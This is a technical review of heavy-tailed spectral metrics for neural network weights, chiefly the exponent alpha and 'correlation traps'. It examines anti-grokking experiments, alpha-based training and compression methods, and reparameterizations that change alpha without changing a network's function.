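The third experiment used an eight-layer GPT2-type transformer and an artificial world of 2,000 entities linked by 200 kinds of relation. The model had to combine two facts it had seen to infer a third it had not seen. For example, if A's mother is B and B's employer is C, then the employer of A's mother is C. Here too, test accuracy rose late and then fell, and traps appeared at about the point where the test loss was lowest. The evidence for the decline may be thin, because Prakash and Martin give 1.5 million as both the number of training steps for this model and the step of the first anti-grokking checkpoint they analysed.

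With weight decay, the digit network's test accuracy declined much less, slipping a little and then staying near its peak for a long time. Prakash and Martin infer that the number of traps reflects how severe the overfitting is. The first layer's trap counts are consistent with this, although the count without weight decay varied widely. The second layer had one trap both with and without weight decay, so a rule that treats any trap as a warning would have flagged a network that was still close to its peak accuracy.

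They also tried to rule out that traps just track the overall size of the weights, using a training run on digits with a different initial scale. The norm of all the weights averaged 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 during it and 27.6 in anti-grokking, while the average trap count was 0, 0 and 4.6. Because the norm and the trap count both rose in anti-grokking, this run does not rule out that explanation. Multiplying every weight by the same constant cannot create a trap, because the edge moves along with the eigenvalues, but growth in a few individual weights would raise both the norm and the trap count.

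Before grokking, the networks had no traps, even though they had memorized their training examples and did badly on new ones, which is overfitting in the ordinary sense. Prakash and Martin treat this phase as a negative control and do not claim that every form of overfitting produces traps. Someone with only a single downloaded model therefore cannot rule out memorization from a trap count of zero.

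Traps can also appear without overfitting. In the digit experiments of *SETOL*, a very high learning rate produced a trap, but training error rose sharply along with test error, which means the network had failed to learn its training set.

All three long runs come from the same two researchers. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), by other authors, discusses anti-grokking and predicts that the collapse will show hysteresis, but its experiments stop at 50,000 steps and so test neither.

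### How α behaves in the same runs

The February paper also tracked the exponent α.

| Matrices | Before grokking | Grokking | Anti-grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Modular addition, mean of eight | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |

In the digit network, α behaves roughly as HT-SR predicts. It falls as the network learns to generalize and drops below 2 when test accuracy collapses. It is less clear whether α gives any warning of the collapse, because Prakash and Martin say in one place that the drop below 2 foreshadows it and in another that the drop comes just after it. At peak test accuracy, the average α was 2.9, some way above the supposed ideal of 2.

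On modular addition, the standard cut-off, which treats an α below 2 as a sign of overfitting, would have flagged the network at its best and passed it after it had declined. At the peak, when the network got 97% of unseen sums right, four of the eight matrices had an α below 2. After the decline, none did, and the lowest α was 3.17. By then, α had returned almost to where it had been before grokking, and the difference between 4.10 and 3.89 is much smaller than the spread among the matrices.

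Prakash and Martin respond that this network is overfitted in every phase. They argue that the power law extends over the whole spectrum, which distorts the fit to the tail, and that the traps make α even less reliable. Their warning about the fit is reasonable, but a network that correctly adds pairs of numbers absent from its training data is not overfitted in the usual sense. Also, α cannot be used to detect overfitting if it can be set aside whenever it disagrees with test accuracy.

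Their analysis of what the network had learned is more informative. Such networks can solve modular addition by representing each number as a combination of waves. Six frequencies carried about 28% of the energy of the embedding matrix (which turns each number into a vector) before grokking, 89% at the peak and 12% after the decline. But the correct answer still had the highest average score over all pairs of inputs. Prakash and Martin call the decline catastrophic forgetting, which seems too strong, because the network still contained the rule under a great deal of added noise.

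### What can survive a shuffle

Shuffling destroys any pattern among the weights, so an outlier in the shuffled matrix must come from the entry values alone, despite the name "correlation trap." This can happen in two simple ways.

One is a few very large entries, each of which has a singular value equal to its size, |a|. The other is a mean that differs from zero. A matrix whose entries all equal m has singular value |m|√(NM). By the outlier threshold for a planted direction, either one pushes an eigenvalue beyond the edge if its singular value exceeds σ(NM)^(1/4), which gives

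|a| > σ(NM)^(1/4) or |m| > σ/(NM)^(1/4).

For a 1000 × 1000 matrix, a single entry above about 32σ is enough, and so is a mean above about 0.03σ. Either must be slightly larger to clear the allowance for Tracy–Widom fluctuations. The February paper proves only that a single entry above about 63σ is enough for a matrix of this size. Chance alone would almost never produce such a large entry or mean. If the entries follow a Laplace distribution, a given entry has less than a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of exceeding 32σ. The average of a million independent entries with mean zero is typically within 0.001σ of zero.

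A shifted mean adds a rank-one matrix, so it can account for at most one trap. Layers with several traps must contain several very large entries, or enough moderately large ones that some land in the same row or column. Prakash and Martin report that several very large entries are the more common cause. When there are only a few, they rarely share a row or column after shuffling, so each must pass the threshold by itself to produce a trap. The trap count is then close to the number of extreme weights.

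The digit network fits this account. In the first layer, the initial weights all lay between −0.29 and 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.165. During anti-grokking, that layer contained a weight of about −14.78, which is 90 initial standard deviations from zero, while the threshold for a 784 × 200 matrix is 20. In the second layer, the most extreme weight was about −4.68, or 14 initial standard deviations, which is almost exactly the threshold for a 200 × 200 matrix. The comparison is rough because the spread of the other weights may also have changed during training.

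The optimizer may be responsible for some of these weights. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so a weight with a tiny but consistent gradient can still move by about the learning rate at every step. At a learning rate of 0.0005, a weight could move by 14.78 in about 30,000 steps, and the run lasted ten million. Without weight decay, nothing steadily pulls the weight back toward zero, which would explain why weight decay reduced the number of traps. Repeating the experiment with plain SGD could help test this explanation.

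WeightWatcher probably doesn't subtract the mean before it shuffles, since the procedure in the May paper has no such step and *SETOL* describes a trap as a sign of an unusually large mean. Martin and Hinrichs acknowledge there that a layer's mean may drift harmlessly, because nothing in training controls it, and suggest that recentring may help. If a layer's only trap disappears when a user subtracts the mean from W and counts again, the mean was the cause.

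Extreme weights may be part of normal operation in large language models. Researchers have found unusually large individual weights in such models, and deleting just one can leave a model unable to produce coherent text. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix, such a weight would count as a trap if it exceeded 64σ, even though the model depends on it.

Prakash and Martin argue against simply inspecting the largest weights, because any cut-off would be arbitrary and depend on scale and architecture. The threshold σ(NM)^(1/4) avoids much of this problem, since it adjusts to both the spread of the weights and the shape of the matrix. Unlike a trap count, reporting the mean and the largest entries in units of σ would also show which of the two causes is present.

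The count also depends on how well the Marchenko–Pastur law fits the shuffled spectrum. For the first layer of the digit network, the KS distance from the fitted law was 0.01 before grokking and 0.02 at the peak, but 0.30 after the collapse, when WeightWatcher found nine traps. Nine outliers among 200 eigenvalues can account for less than 0.05 of that distance, so the rest of the spectrum also fitted badly and the position of the edge is uncertain.

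### Harmful and benign traps

Some evidence shows that traps can affect a network's behaviour. In anti-grokking, the digit network classified almost any image of random noise as a 5, with nearly constant confidence. When Prakash and Martin scrambled the pixels of digit images, the network assigned most of them to a few classes, especially 5. They conclude that it had come to rely more on an image's overall brightness than on the digit's shape. When they replaced a trap direction in the first layer with a random one, the bias towards 5 became much weaker. A trap they had removed usually came back with further training.

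Since some traps make no difference, Prakash and Martin propose a test of their effect that needs no real data. A trap belongs to the shuffled matrix, so they first map it back to the original positions of the weights. They then replace it with a random vector and feed both the original and the altered network random inputs, which are tokens for the transformers and Gaussian noise for the digit network. They compare the output probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the cases they examined, removing traps with a larger divergence also changed the test error more.

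They call a trap harmful if replacing it changes the outputs and either improves or worsens test accuracy, and benign if test accuracy hardly changes. A trap that helps the network therefore counts as harmful. In their experiments, removing a trap mostly either lowered test accuracy further, along with training accuracy, or had very little effect. The divergence measures how much a trap matters, but finding out whether it does damage requires labelled test data, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

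The software for such interventions is also at an early stage. WeightWatcher's guide *Correlation Trap Workflow (analyze_traps and remove_traps)* warns that these two functions were "vibe coded", meaning written largely by AI from loose instructions, and have not been tested extensively. It advises users to remove one trap at a time and compare the model's scores on real tasks before and after.

### The scan of gpt-oss

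Prakash and Martin also counted traps in every layer of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. They found many, and suggest that large language models may be overfitting their training data in potentially harmful ways. The February paper had already reported that unusually many layers of these two models have an α below 2.

In the small networks, the evidence that traps accompany overfitting comes from comparing trap counts with test accuracy over time, but the gpt-oss scan has no such comparison. Prakash and Martin publish the number of traps per layer for these models, but not the layer means or largest weights that would show where the traps come from. They also don't report the random-input test. Ordinary outlier weights or shifted means could explain the gpt-oss traps as well as overfitting could.

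They describe the scan as screening evidence that does not establish harmful behaviour. They also warn against using trap counts as universal scores of model quality or safety without further tests on probes and real tasks. Yet in the same section they suggest that regulators could use traps as an unbiased way to gauge a model's safety without access to any data. Their results support the warning better than the suggestion, because the trap count missed memorization before grokking and flagged a network with weight decay that had lost little accuracy.

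## Methods that act on the exponent

Most of the evidence so far comes from observing networks. If α measures how well training has gone in each layer, developers should also be able to improve a network by treating layers differently according to their α. Several methods do this, and most work better than treating all layers the same. However, such a method can also work because α correlates with something simpler, such as a layer's depth, type or sensitivity to change.

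### The common recipe

Developers usually train all layers at the same learning rate. TempBalance, a method from Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*, instead computes α for every layer once per epoch and gives layer i the learning rate

η · [s₁ + (s₂ − s₁)(αᵢ − α_min)/(α_max − α_min)].

η is the ordinary learning rate, and α_min and α_max are the lowest and highest α in the network. The best results usually came with s₁ near 0.5 and s₂ near 1.5. With those values and an η of 0.1, three layers with α of 2.5, 3.0 and 4.5 have learning rates of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.15.

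Only the relative position of each α matters in this formula, so doubling every α, or adding 3 to each, leaves the learning rates unchanged. Zhou and colleagues see the insensitivity to scale as an advantage because different estimators give different values of α. They use the half-spectrum Hill rule because searching for the start of the tail made training unstable.

In tests on four image classification data sets, with five random starts per setting, TempBalance gave higher accuracy than SGD with a tuned learning rate in every setting. In most settings it also beat a penalty on each layer's largest singular value. Replacing α in the formula with the spectral norm or weighted alpha lowered accuracy. *Model Balancing Helps Low-data Training and Fine-tuning* (2024) extends the method to transformers and to fine-tuning on little data, but replaces the linear formula with one that worked better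 there.

### Weight decay in language models

*AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to weight decay. Every 500 steps, it assigns stronger decay to matrices with a high α and weaker decay to those with a low α. The paper tests this by training language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters at three base decay strengths. The table gives the perplexities.

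| Parameters | Uniform, base 10⁻⁶ | AlphaDecay, base 10⁻⁶ | Best uniform | Best AlphaDecay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 33.03 | 32.61 | 32.39 | 31.56 |
| 135 million | 24.14 | 23.49 | 22.99 | 22.55 |
| 350 million | 17.50 | 16.88 | 16.74 | 16.66 |
| 1 billion | 15.03 | 14.63 | 14.66 | 14.55 |

Comparing the methods at the same base strength overstates AlphaDecay's advantage, because AlphaDecay multiplies the base by a factor of 0.67 to 5 at this setting and so usually applies more decay overall. At 350 million parameters, its advantage is 0.62 at a base of 10⁻⁶, but only 0.08 when each method uses its best base. With each method at its best base, the gain is 2.6% for the smallest model and less than 1% for the two largest.

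The gain for the 135-million-parameter model is not due to chance. Over six random starts at a base decay of 5 × 10⁻⁶, perplexity averaged 22.54 with AlphaDecay and 23.12 with uniform decay, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. For the two smaller models, He and colleagues also tested additional strengths of uniform decay. Perplexity had nearly stopped improving at the strongest, so stronger decay alone does not explain the gain at those sizes.

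Matrix type might explain AlphaDecay's results. In all four models, the attention matrices are square and the MLP matrices are about 2.7 times as long as they are wide. Under the half-spectrum rule that He and colleagues use, noise matrices of these two shapes have an α of about 2.1 and 3.0, respectively. AlphaDecay therefore applies stronger decay to MLP matrices than to attention matrices before the model has learned anything. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which tuning decay separately for attention and MLP matrices substantially improved training. Comparing AlphaDecay with a fixed ratio between the two decay strengths would show what α contributes beyond matrix type.

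The improvement also depends on the shape of the formula that sets weight decay from α. In the 60-million-parameter model, at a base weight decay of 10⁻⁵, the linear formula lowered perplexity by 0.82, a sigmoid-like version by 0.19, and a square-root version by 0.06. All three are meant to give more decay to matrices with a higher α, so the improvement depends on more than ranking the matrices correctly.

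### Pruning and quantization

α is also used in compression. Pruning sets some of a trained model's weights to zero, and the share removed is called the sparsity. *AlphaPruning* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) averages α over the matrices in each transformer block (an attention layer and an MLP). It then uses the linear formula, scaled to reach the intended overall sparsity, to remove fewer weights from blocks with a low α.

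Pruning LLaMA-7B to 70% sparsity reduced its average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks less with AlphaPruning than with uniform sparsity. The original model scored 60.1%. With Wanda, an established method for choosing which weights to remove within a matrix, accuracy was 36.7% at uniform sparsity and 44.4% with AlphaPruning. With SparseGPT, another such method, it was 41.5% and 45.5%.

The largest improvement in the paper is less meaningful. When Lu and colleagues removed the smallest weights, AlphaPruning cut perplexity from 48,419 to 231, but the original model's perplexity was 5.68. Accuracy rose only from 32.3% to 35.7%, about chance level for these tasks. Light fine-tuning of the models pruned with SparseGPT also shrank AlphaPruning's advantage from 4.0 points to 0.5, as accuracy was then 49.5% with AlphaPruning and 49.0% at uniform sparsity.

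Quantization saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. It is particularly useful for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts. Each token passes through only a few experts, but all of them must stay in memory. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaQ*, choose between one and four bits for each expert matrix. Their method does not use the linear formula. Instead it minimizes the sum over matrices of

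(α̃/α)^γ · Var(W) · 2^(−2b),

subject to a limit on total memory. Here b is the number of bits, α̃ is the median α, and γ sets how strongly α counts. Each extra bit cuts a matrix's rounding noise, the part after the first factor, to a quarter, and noise counts for more in matrices with a low α. The method also uses FARMS, the correction for matrix shape by Hu and colleagues, so shape should matter less than in AlphaDecay.

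The table gives average accuracy on five tasks at 2.5 bits per weight. PMQ, a competing method, uses sample data to estimate how important each expert is.

| Model | 16 bits | "Uniform" | PMQ | AlphaQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8×7B | 77.4 | 67.9 | 70.4 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeekV2-Lite | 71.0 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 66.7 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 67.9 | 52.0 | 62.2 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.8 | 68.8 | 65.9 | 69.6 |

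AlphaQ did best on all four models, leading the second-best method by 0.4 to 3.0 points. At 3.5 bits, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 68.0 with AlphaQ, as good as the original model, but PMQ reached 67.8. AlphaQ needs no data to allocate the bits, though quantizing the models in these tests still used 128 text samples.

### What α adds to simpler indicators

Some of these experiments replaced α with another indicator and kept the rest of the method. The table gives the improvement over uniform treatment. The weight decay results are for the 135-million-parameter model at the best base strength, and the pruning results are for LLaMA-7B at 70% sparsity. OWL is a separate pruning method that allocates sparsity according to unusually large activations (activations are the signals that pass between layers).

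| Indicator | Weight decay (fall in perplexity) | Pruning with Wanda (accuracy points) | Pruning with SparseGPT (accuracy points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.44 | 7.69 | 3.96 |
| Weighted alpha | – | 6.84 | 2.31 |
| Stable rank | – | 3.01 | 1.45 |
| Matrix entropy | – | 2.66 | 2.01 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.15 |
| Spectral norm | −0.01 | −3.58 | −0.38 |
| Gradient norm (needs data) | 0.28 | – | – |
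| OWL (needs data) | – | 6.68 | 3.13 |

α did best in every column, so it is more than a substitute for the size of the weights. But the gradient norm achieved 63% of α's gain in weight decay, and OWL achieved 87% and 79% of its gain in pruning. Over the best alternative, α's advantage was 0.16 in perplexity for weight decay and about 0.8 accuracy points for pruning.

The AlphaQ experiments include a similar comparison on the OLMoE model at three bits per weight. Accuracy was 64.7% with uniform bits, 63.7% when the allocation used only rounding noise, and 66.2% when it used only α. Combining the two gave 67.1%, so α alone achieved about 60% of the combined method's gain over uniform bits.

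Depth could also explain the gain in these comparisons. In LLaMA-7B, α and stable rank are both low in the early blocks and higher in the later ones, so AlphaPruning mostly spares the early blocks. A developer could spare the same blocks without computing any spectrum. The main pruning comparisons include neither a rule based only on depth nor one that assigns the measured α values to blocks at random. If random assignment eliminated the gain and the depth rule kept most of it, depth would be the better explanation.

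To average 2.5 bits with whole-number bit widths, AlphaQ's "uniform" baseline gives three bits to the first half of the blocks and two to the second half, which makes it a crude depth rule. AlphaQ beat this baseline by 0.8 to 13.2 points, so α adds something to such a rule, at least for quantization. Matrix type could still explain the gain, because the three matrices within an expert often differ in α.

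### From layers to whole models

Even a complete set of controls would show only that α helps to allocate resources within a model. The linear formula assigns the same settings to a network with α values of 2, 3 and 4 as to one with 7, 8 and 9, although the second network would be much worse according to HT-SR. The formula's success is therefore not evidence for the usual range of 2 to 6 or for an ideal value of 2.

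The methods also interpret a low α differently. Zhou and colleagues treat it as a sign that a layer is overtrained relative to the others, so TempBalance lowers that layer's learning rate, while Lu and colleagues treat it as a sign of good training, so AlphaPruning prunes the layer less. Both rules can be useful because each method needs only a consistent difference between layers, but the two interpretations can't both be correct for the same layer.

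Which layers to compress least also depends on the compression method. Low-rank approximation discards a matrix's smallest singular values and keeps the largest. When Lu and colleagues applied it to LLaMA-7B, compressing the heavy-tailed layers more worked better than compressing them less, the opposite of their result for pruning. A likely reason is that a few large singular values dominate a heavy-tailed matrix, so removing the small ones changes it little, whereas pruning individual weights disturbs the whole spectrum. If so, α indicates how a matrix will respond to a particular change but does not measure its quality.

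A relationship with α that holds across the layers of one model may not hold across models, and can even reverse. Lu and colleagues trained and pruned four models with different average α. Models with a lower average α were easier to prune, but within a model, layers with a lower α were harder to prune.

### Pushing α itself

Changing α directly is a better test of whether heavier tails improve a network. In *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) added to the loss a penalty that falls as the tails get heavier. One version penalizes weighted alpha and another stable rank. To avoid over-regularization, some variants weaken the penalty during training or switch it off below a threshold.

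On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 reached 92.65% accuracy without any penalty, 93.15% with weight decay, 93.04% with the weighted-alpha penalty and 93.19% with the stable-rank penalty. The stable-rank penalty's lead over weight decay is smaller than the standard error of either result. In a small fully connected network, the weighted-alpha and stable-rank penalties beat weight decay by 0.16 and 0.26 points. Shrinking the weights lowers weighted alpha, so part of the weighted-alpha penalty's effect may be the same as weight decay's.

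Martin goes further and aims for a specific value. His optimizer extension, WW-PGD, lets an ordinary optimizer train for one epoch and then adjusts each layer:

1. Select the leading eigenvalues, using a number between the size of the fitted tail and the number that the trace-log condition selects.
2. Move them part of the way towards a spectrum in which the k-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k, which corresponds to α = 2. Keep their product constant.
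3. Rebuild the matrix with its original singular vectors, and blend it with the matrix that the optimizer produced.

He tested this on a three-layer MNIST network, with five runs of 35 epochs. With AdamW alone, the first layer's α was below 2 for most of training, and the third layer's was far above 2. WW-PGD moved all three layers' α towards 2, but test accuracy stayed close to that of AdamW alone or slightly below it. If an α below 2 meant that the first layer was overfitted, raising it towards 2 should have improved test accuracy. Standard networks already do so well on MNIST that a small benefit might not have shown up, but the results give no sign that α = 2 is better.

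Martin also reports preliminary results in which WW-PGD restored the test accuracy of a digit classifier after it had collapsed during very long training. The recovery may be due to shrinking the large singular values that come from such a network's extreme weights, which WW-PGD would tend to do, rather than to bringing α to 2. Clipping the largest weights and then resuming ordinary training would help separate the two explanations. Training networks with α held fixed, which the next section covers, would also help.

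## Changing the spectrum without changing the function

Methods that act on α usually change a network's outputs along with its spectrum, so it is hard to tell which change caused the result. A stricter test changes the spectrum while keeping the outputs fixed. Two networks that compute the same function have the same test error, so a metric that differs between them must depend on something besides that function.

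### Exact changes

In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by any positive number b and dividing the next layer's weight matrix by b leaves every output the same. Mason-Williams and colleagues use this to prove that a layer's norms, weighted alpha and log α-norm can be made larger or smaller than any chosen value without changing the network's function. The rescaling does not change α, which measures the shape of the spectrum.

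They add that the same conclusion holds after averaging over layers, but this is wrong for some of the metrics in the 2021 survey by Martin and colleagues, which averages logarithms. The log norm rises by 2 log b in one layer and falls by 2 log b in the next, so its average stays the same. Average weighted alpha does change if the two layers have different exponents. In a two-layer network it changes by (α₁ − α₂) log b, so with exponents of 3 and 4 and b = 100 it falls by 2.

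Rescaling a whole layer is a special case of a more general change:

W₁ → AW₁, W₂ → W₂A⁻¹,

where A is any invertible matrix and the first layer's offsets also become A times their old values. If nothing nonlinear lies between the layers, the function stays exactly the same, because W₂A⁻¹AW₁ = W₂W₁. With a nonlinear function in between, only some choices of A work.

| Choice of A | Where the function stays exactly the same | Effect on α |
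|---|---|---|
| One factor b for the whole layer | Linear and ReLU layers | None |
| Reordering the hidden units | Any function applied to each unit separately | None |
| Rotation | Linear layers, and a few special nonlinear functions | None |
| A separate positive factor for each hidden unit | Linear and ReLU layers | Can change |
| Any invertible matrix | Linear layers | Can change |

Rotations and reorderings don't change α because AᵀA = I for both, which makes (AW₁)ᵀ(AW₁) equal to W₁ᵀW₁. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey of such changes, describes one kind of nonlinear function that permits rotations. It keeps the input's direction and scales the input by a factor that depends only on its length.

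A small example shows how α can change. Both layers start as diag(2, 1), where diag(a, b) is the 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with diagonal entries a and b. For each layer's weight matrix W, the eigenvalues of WᵀW are proportional to 4 and 1. With the smaller one as λ_min, the Hill formula gives α = 1 + 1/ln 4 ≈ 1.72.

| A | New W₁ | New W₂ | α of W₁ | α of W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | diag(2, 1) | diag(2, 1) | 1.72 | 1.72 |
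| diag(4, 1) | diag(8, 1) | diag(0.5, 1) | 1.24 | 1.72 |
| diag(0.51, 1) | diag(1.02, 1) | diag(3.92, 1) | 26.2 | 1.37 |

The product W₂W₁ is diag(4, 1) in every row. Two eigenvalues are too few for a meaningful fit, but the algebra is the same for large matrices. These choices of A also leave the function unchanged when there is a ReLU between the layers, because they only multiply each hidden unit by a positive factor. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes this rescaling for ReLU networks in general, with an independent factor for each hidden unit.

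α is therefore not safe from exact function-preserving changes, even in an ordinary ReLU network. One could even manufacture a heavy tail. If the rows of a large noise matrix are multiplied by factors whose squares follow a power law, the largest eigenvalues follow roughly the same power law, and dividing the matching columns of the next layer preserves the function.

Batch normalization, which many image classifiers use, makes this even easier. It rescales each unit's signal to a standard size, so multiplying the unit's incoming weights by a positive factor has almost no effect on the network's output. The next layer's weights need no adjustment to cancel the factor, so the average log norms can change too.

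### Language models under rescaling

Transformers also contain linear pairs, namely the value and output matrices of each attention head. The value matrix turns every token into a vector, the head takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the output matrix maps the result back. Averaging is linear, so one can insert any invertible A and its inverse between the two matrices without changing the function, and A can differ between heads. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) treats this pair as a known redundancy of the architecture.

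Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that α is robust to changes that preserve a language model's outputs. Both results are correct, because Zhang and colleagues tested only changes that cannot affect α. They multiplied a whole query matrix by one random factor and divided the key matrix by the same factor, and did the same with the value and output matrices. In the MLP, they reordered the hidden units. The main text describes the MLP test as a change of basis, but the appendix gives only the reordering. Their similarity score between the original and altered models stayed at 1, which follows from the algebra.

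The test would have changed α if it had rescaled a single attention head. LLaMA-2-7B, the main test model, has 32 attention heads per layer, each with 128 rows of the value matrix. Multiplying one head's rows by 10 and dividing the matching columns of the output matrix by 10 preserves the function exactly, but would lift roughly 128 of the value matrix's 4,096 eigenvalues far above the rest. The model's MLP also allows a separate factor for each hidden unit, applied to one of the two input matrices and undone in the output matrix.

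For a linear pair, one can avoid the problem by computing the spectrum of the product W₂W₁, which does not depend on A. In ReLU networks, one can rescale every hidden unit so that its incoming weights have length one before computing the spectrum. Either method would require a new calibration, since the usual range of 2 to 6 comes from separate matrices as developers published them.

### Replacing whole layers

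Mason-Williams and colleagues test α with larger changes that preserve the function only approximately. They build on a finding by Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and Yoram Singer that some layers of a trained network are "robust", meaning that the network still works when untrained weights replace the layer's trained ones. Replacing the weights of other, "critical" layers ruins the network. The untrained weights can be the layer's own values from before training (re-initialization) or new random values from the same distribution (re-randomization).

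Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist first made the argument for digit networks in a workshop paper, *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant* (2025), and extended it to larger models in a 2026 paper. The digit experiment uses 100 networks with six weight matrices each and an average test accuracy of 96.8%. The table shows the effect of replacing one layer.

| Layer | Accuracy lost after re-initialization (points) | Predictions unchanged after re-initialization | Accuracy lost after re-randomization (points) |
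|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 57% | 86.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 92% | 86.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 96% | 86.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 97% | 87.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 96% | 87.0 |
| 6 (output) | 7.0 | 91% | 86.8 |

Re-initializing a middle layer lowers performance by between 1.4 and 6.3 points. The layer's α, which averaged about 4 after training, returns to its value before training, which is well above 6 for most layers of this size. A network can therefore work well with a layer that would count as untrained under the usual range of α.

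However, the layer is untrained, so the classification based on α is correct. The mistake is to infer from one untrained layer that the network performs badly.

The team also re-randomized single layers in four larger models, ten times per layer. Re-randomizing one of the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values in ViT lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 79.1% to an average of 77.8%, although the new matrices had a mean α of 18. In GPT2-Large, the same change lowered accuracy on WikiText-103 from 43.9% to 43.6%, with a mean α of 23. These models have skip connections, which carry the signal around each layer, so a random layer may add only a little noise. ResNet34 also has skip connections, but its accuracy fell from 73.3% to an average of 2.5% for one type of convolution and 36.4% for another.

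The next table gives the rank correlation between α and performance after a layer is replaced. It also gives the share of altered networks that stayed within 10% of their original accuracy, with separate figures for networks whose new layer had an α between 2 and 6 and for those whose new layer had an α outside that range.

| Model | Rank correlation | Stayed accurate, α between 2 and 6 | Stayed accurate, α outside 2 to 6 |
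|---|---|---|---|
| Digit networks | −0.053 | 44% | 39% |
| ResNet34 | 0.006 | 0 of 25 | 2% |
| ViT | −0.036 | 12 of 12 | 84% |
| GPT2 | −0.038 | 5 of 7 | 90% |
| GPT2-Large | −0.134 | 7 of 8 | 97% |

(The paper labels the last two columns as true and false positive rates. That cannot be right, because it gives a false positive rate of 80% for Pythia-1B, where no replaced layer had an α in the range and so none could be a false positive. The counts are calculated from its results by layer type.)

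α clearly fails to predict which replacements do damage, but the near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Every replacement is a random matrix. Among random matrices of one shape, α varies only because of fitting error, so there is no reason to expect it to correlate with anything. In the digit networks, the re-initialized and re-randomized layers even come from the same distribution. No metric computed from that layer alone could tell them apart, however good it was at assessing trained layers.

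The replacement differs in how it fits the rest of the network, since the other layers were trained alongside the original one. When the team gave a re-randomized layer the signs of its initial weights but kept the new magnitudes, accuracy improved. They also measured how often corresponding neurons in the new and trained layers differed in whether they activated. This rate had an average rank correlation of −0.78 with accuracy. But computing it requires test data and the undamaged layer, and someone who has downloaded a damaged model doesn't have that layer.

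The original starting values mattered much less in Pythia-1B, whose developers published its initial weights, than in the digit networks. Re-initializing a layer's combined query, key and value matrix lowered accuracy from 47.7% to an average of 42.2%, and re-randomizing it lowered accuracy to 41.6%. For the first MLP matrix, the averages were 33.3% and 32.2%. These losses of 5.5 to 15.5 points are too large to call the function preserved.

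### Broken models with a good average

Supporters of HT-SR could reply that α is meant to be averaged over a whole model, and that one bad layer should have little effect. This is true for GPT2-Large, where replacing one of the 145 matrices with a matrix whose α is 23 raises the mean only from 4.0 to about 4.1 and hardly changes accuracy.

The mean α across layers is not a reliable sign of damage in ResNet34. With its first layer re-randomized, ResNet34 classifies only 0.4% of images correctly. The new layer has an average α of 14.4, but it is one of 37 layers, so the mean rises from 3.4 to at most 3.8. This is well within the usual range and lower than the intact ViT's mean of 4.3. Checking each layer separately would reveal the random matrix, but it would also flag the harmless replacements in ViT.

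A good α in every layer doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Mason-Williams and colleagues built untrained digit-recognition networks with chosen spectra and random singular vectors. Networks with a mean α between 2 and 6 were no more accurate than the others, as expected when the singular vectors are random.

### Training with unusual spectra

Replacing layers produces networks that ordinary training would not. The team therefore also trained networks whose spectra were unusual from the start.

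One experiment trained 410 networks on digits after raising the singular values of each initial weight matrix to a chosen power. A power of zero makes all the singular values equal and α extremely large, while a very high power leaves one dominant direction and α near zero. Networks that started with an α between 1 and 3 did not learn, probably because too few directions carried any signal, and their α stayed about the same. The others learned. In those that started above 6, α fell towards the usual range, though some networks performed well while α was still outside it.

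Networks that started with a higher α generally ended with a higher α, especially when the fit used at least 50 tail eigenvalues. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that trained models have an α between 2 and 6 partly because of how developers initialize them. This is probably right, but it doesn't explain differences between models with standard initializations, because in their tests five common schemes gave 512 × 512 layers almost the same median α, between 8.9 and 9.1. Networks that started with a high α also moved towards the usual range as they learned, which agrees with HT-SR.

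In a second experiment, the team kept α fixed throughout training by writing each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, freezing the singular values in Σ, and training only the directions in U and V. They trained ten networks in each of three groups, with α between 2 and 6, 10 and 12, or 18 and 20. They report no meaningful difference in accuracy between the groups. The group with the highest α reached 90.2%, compared with 96.8% for normal training.

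The spectra were probably too similar for this result to show that α does not matter. The team took them from random initializations that had the desired α, and among such matrices α varies mainly because of fitting error. The three groups may therefore have differed in their measured α without differing much in how heavy their tails were.

A third experiment compares spectra that do differ. All the networks started with every singular value equal to 1, and the team chose which of the three factors to train.

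| Factors trained | Test accuracy | Mean α at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Σ only | 37.2% | 10.2 |
| U only | 93.2% | About 100,000 |
| V only | 94.9% | About 100,000 |
| U and V | 95.5% | About 100,000 |
| U and Σ | 96.5% | 26.2 |
| V and Σ | 97.4% | 33.3 |
| All three | 97.5% | 34.5 |

An α of 100,000 is meaningless as an exponent because it comes from fitting a power law to equal numbers, but the result shows that a network can reach 95.5% accuracy with no tail. The networks in which all three factors were trained are the strongest counterexample in the paper. Their mean α was 34.5, far outside the usual range, yet they were slightly more accurate than the 100 normally trained networks, whose layers had mean α values between 3.8 and 4.8. They were unusual in their initialization and in the separate training of the three factors, but no layer was replaced and the spectrum was not frozen.

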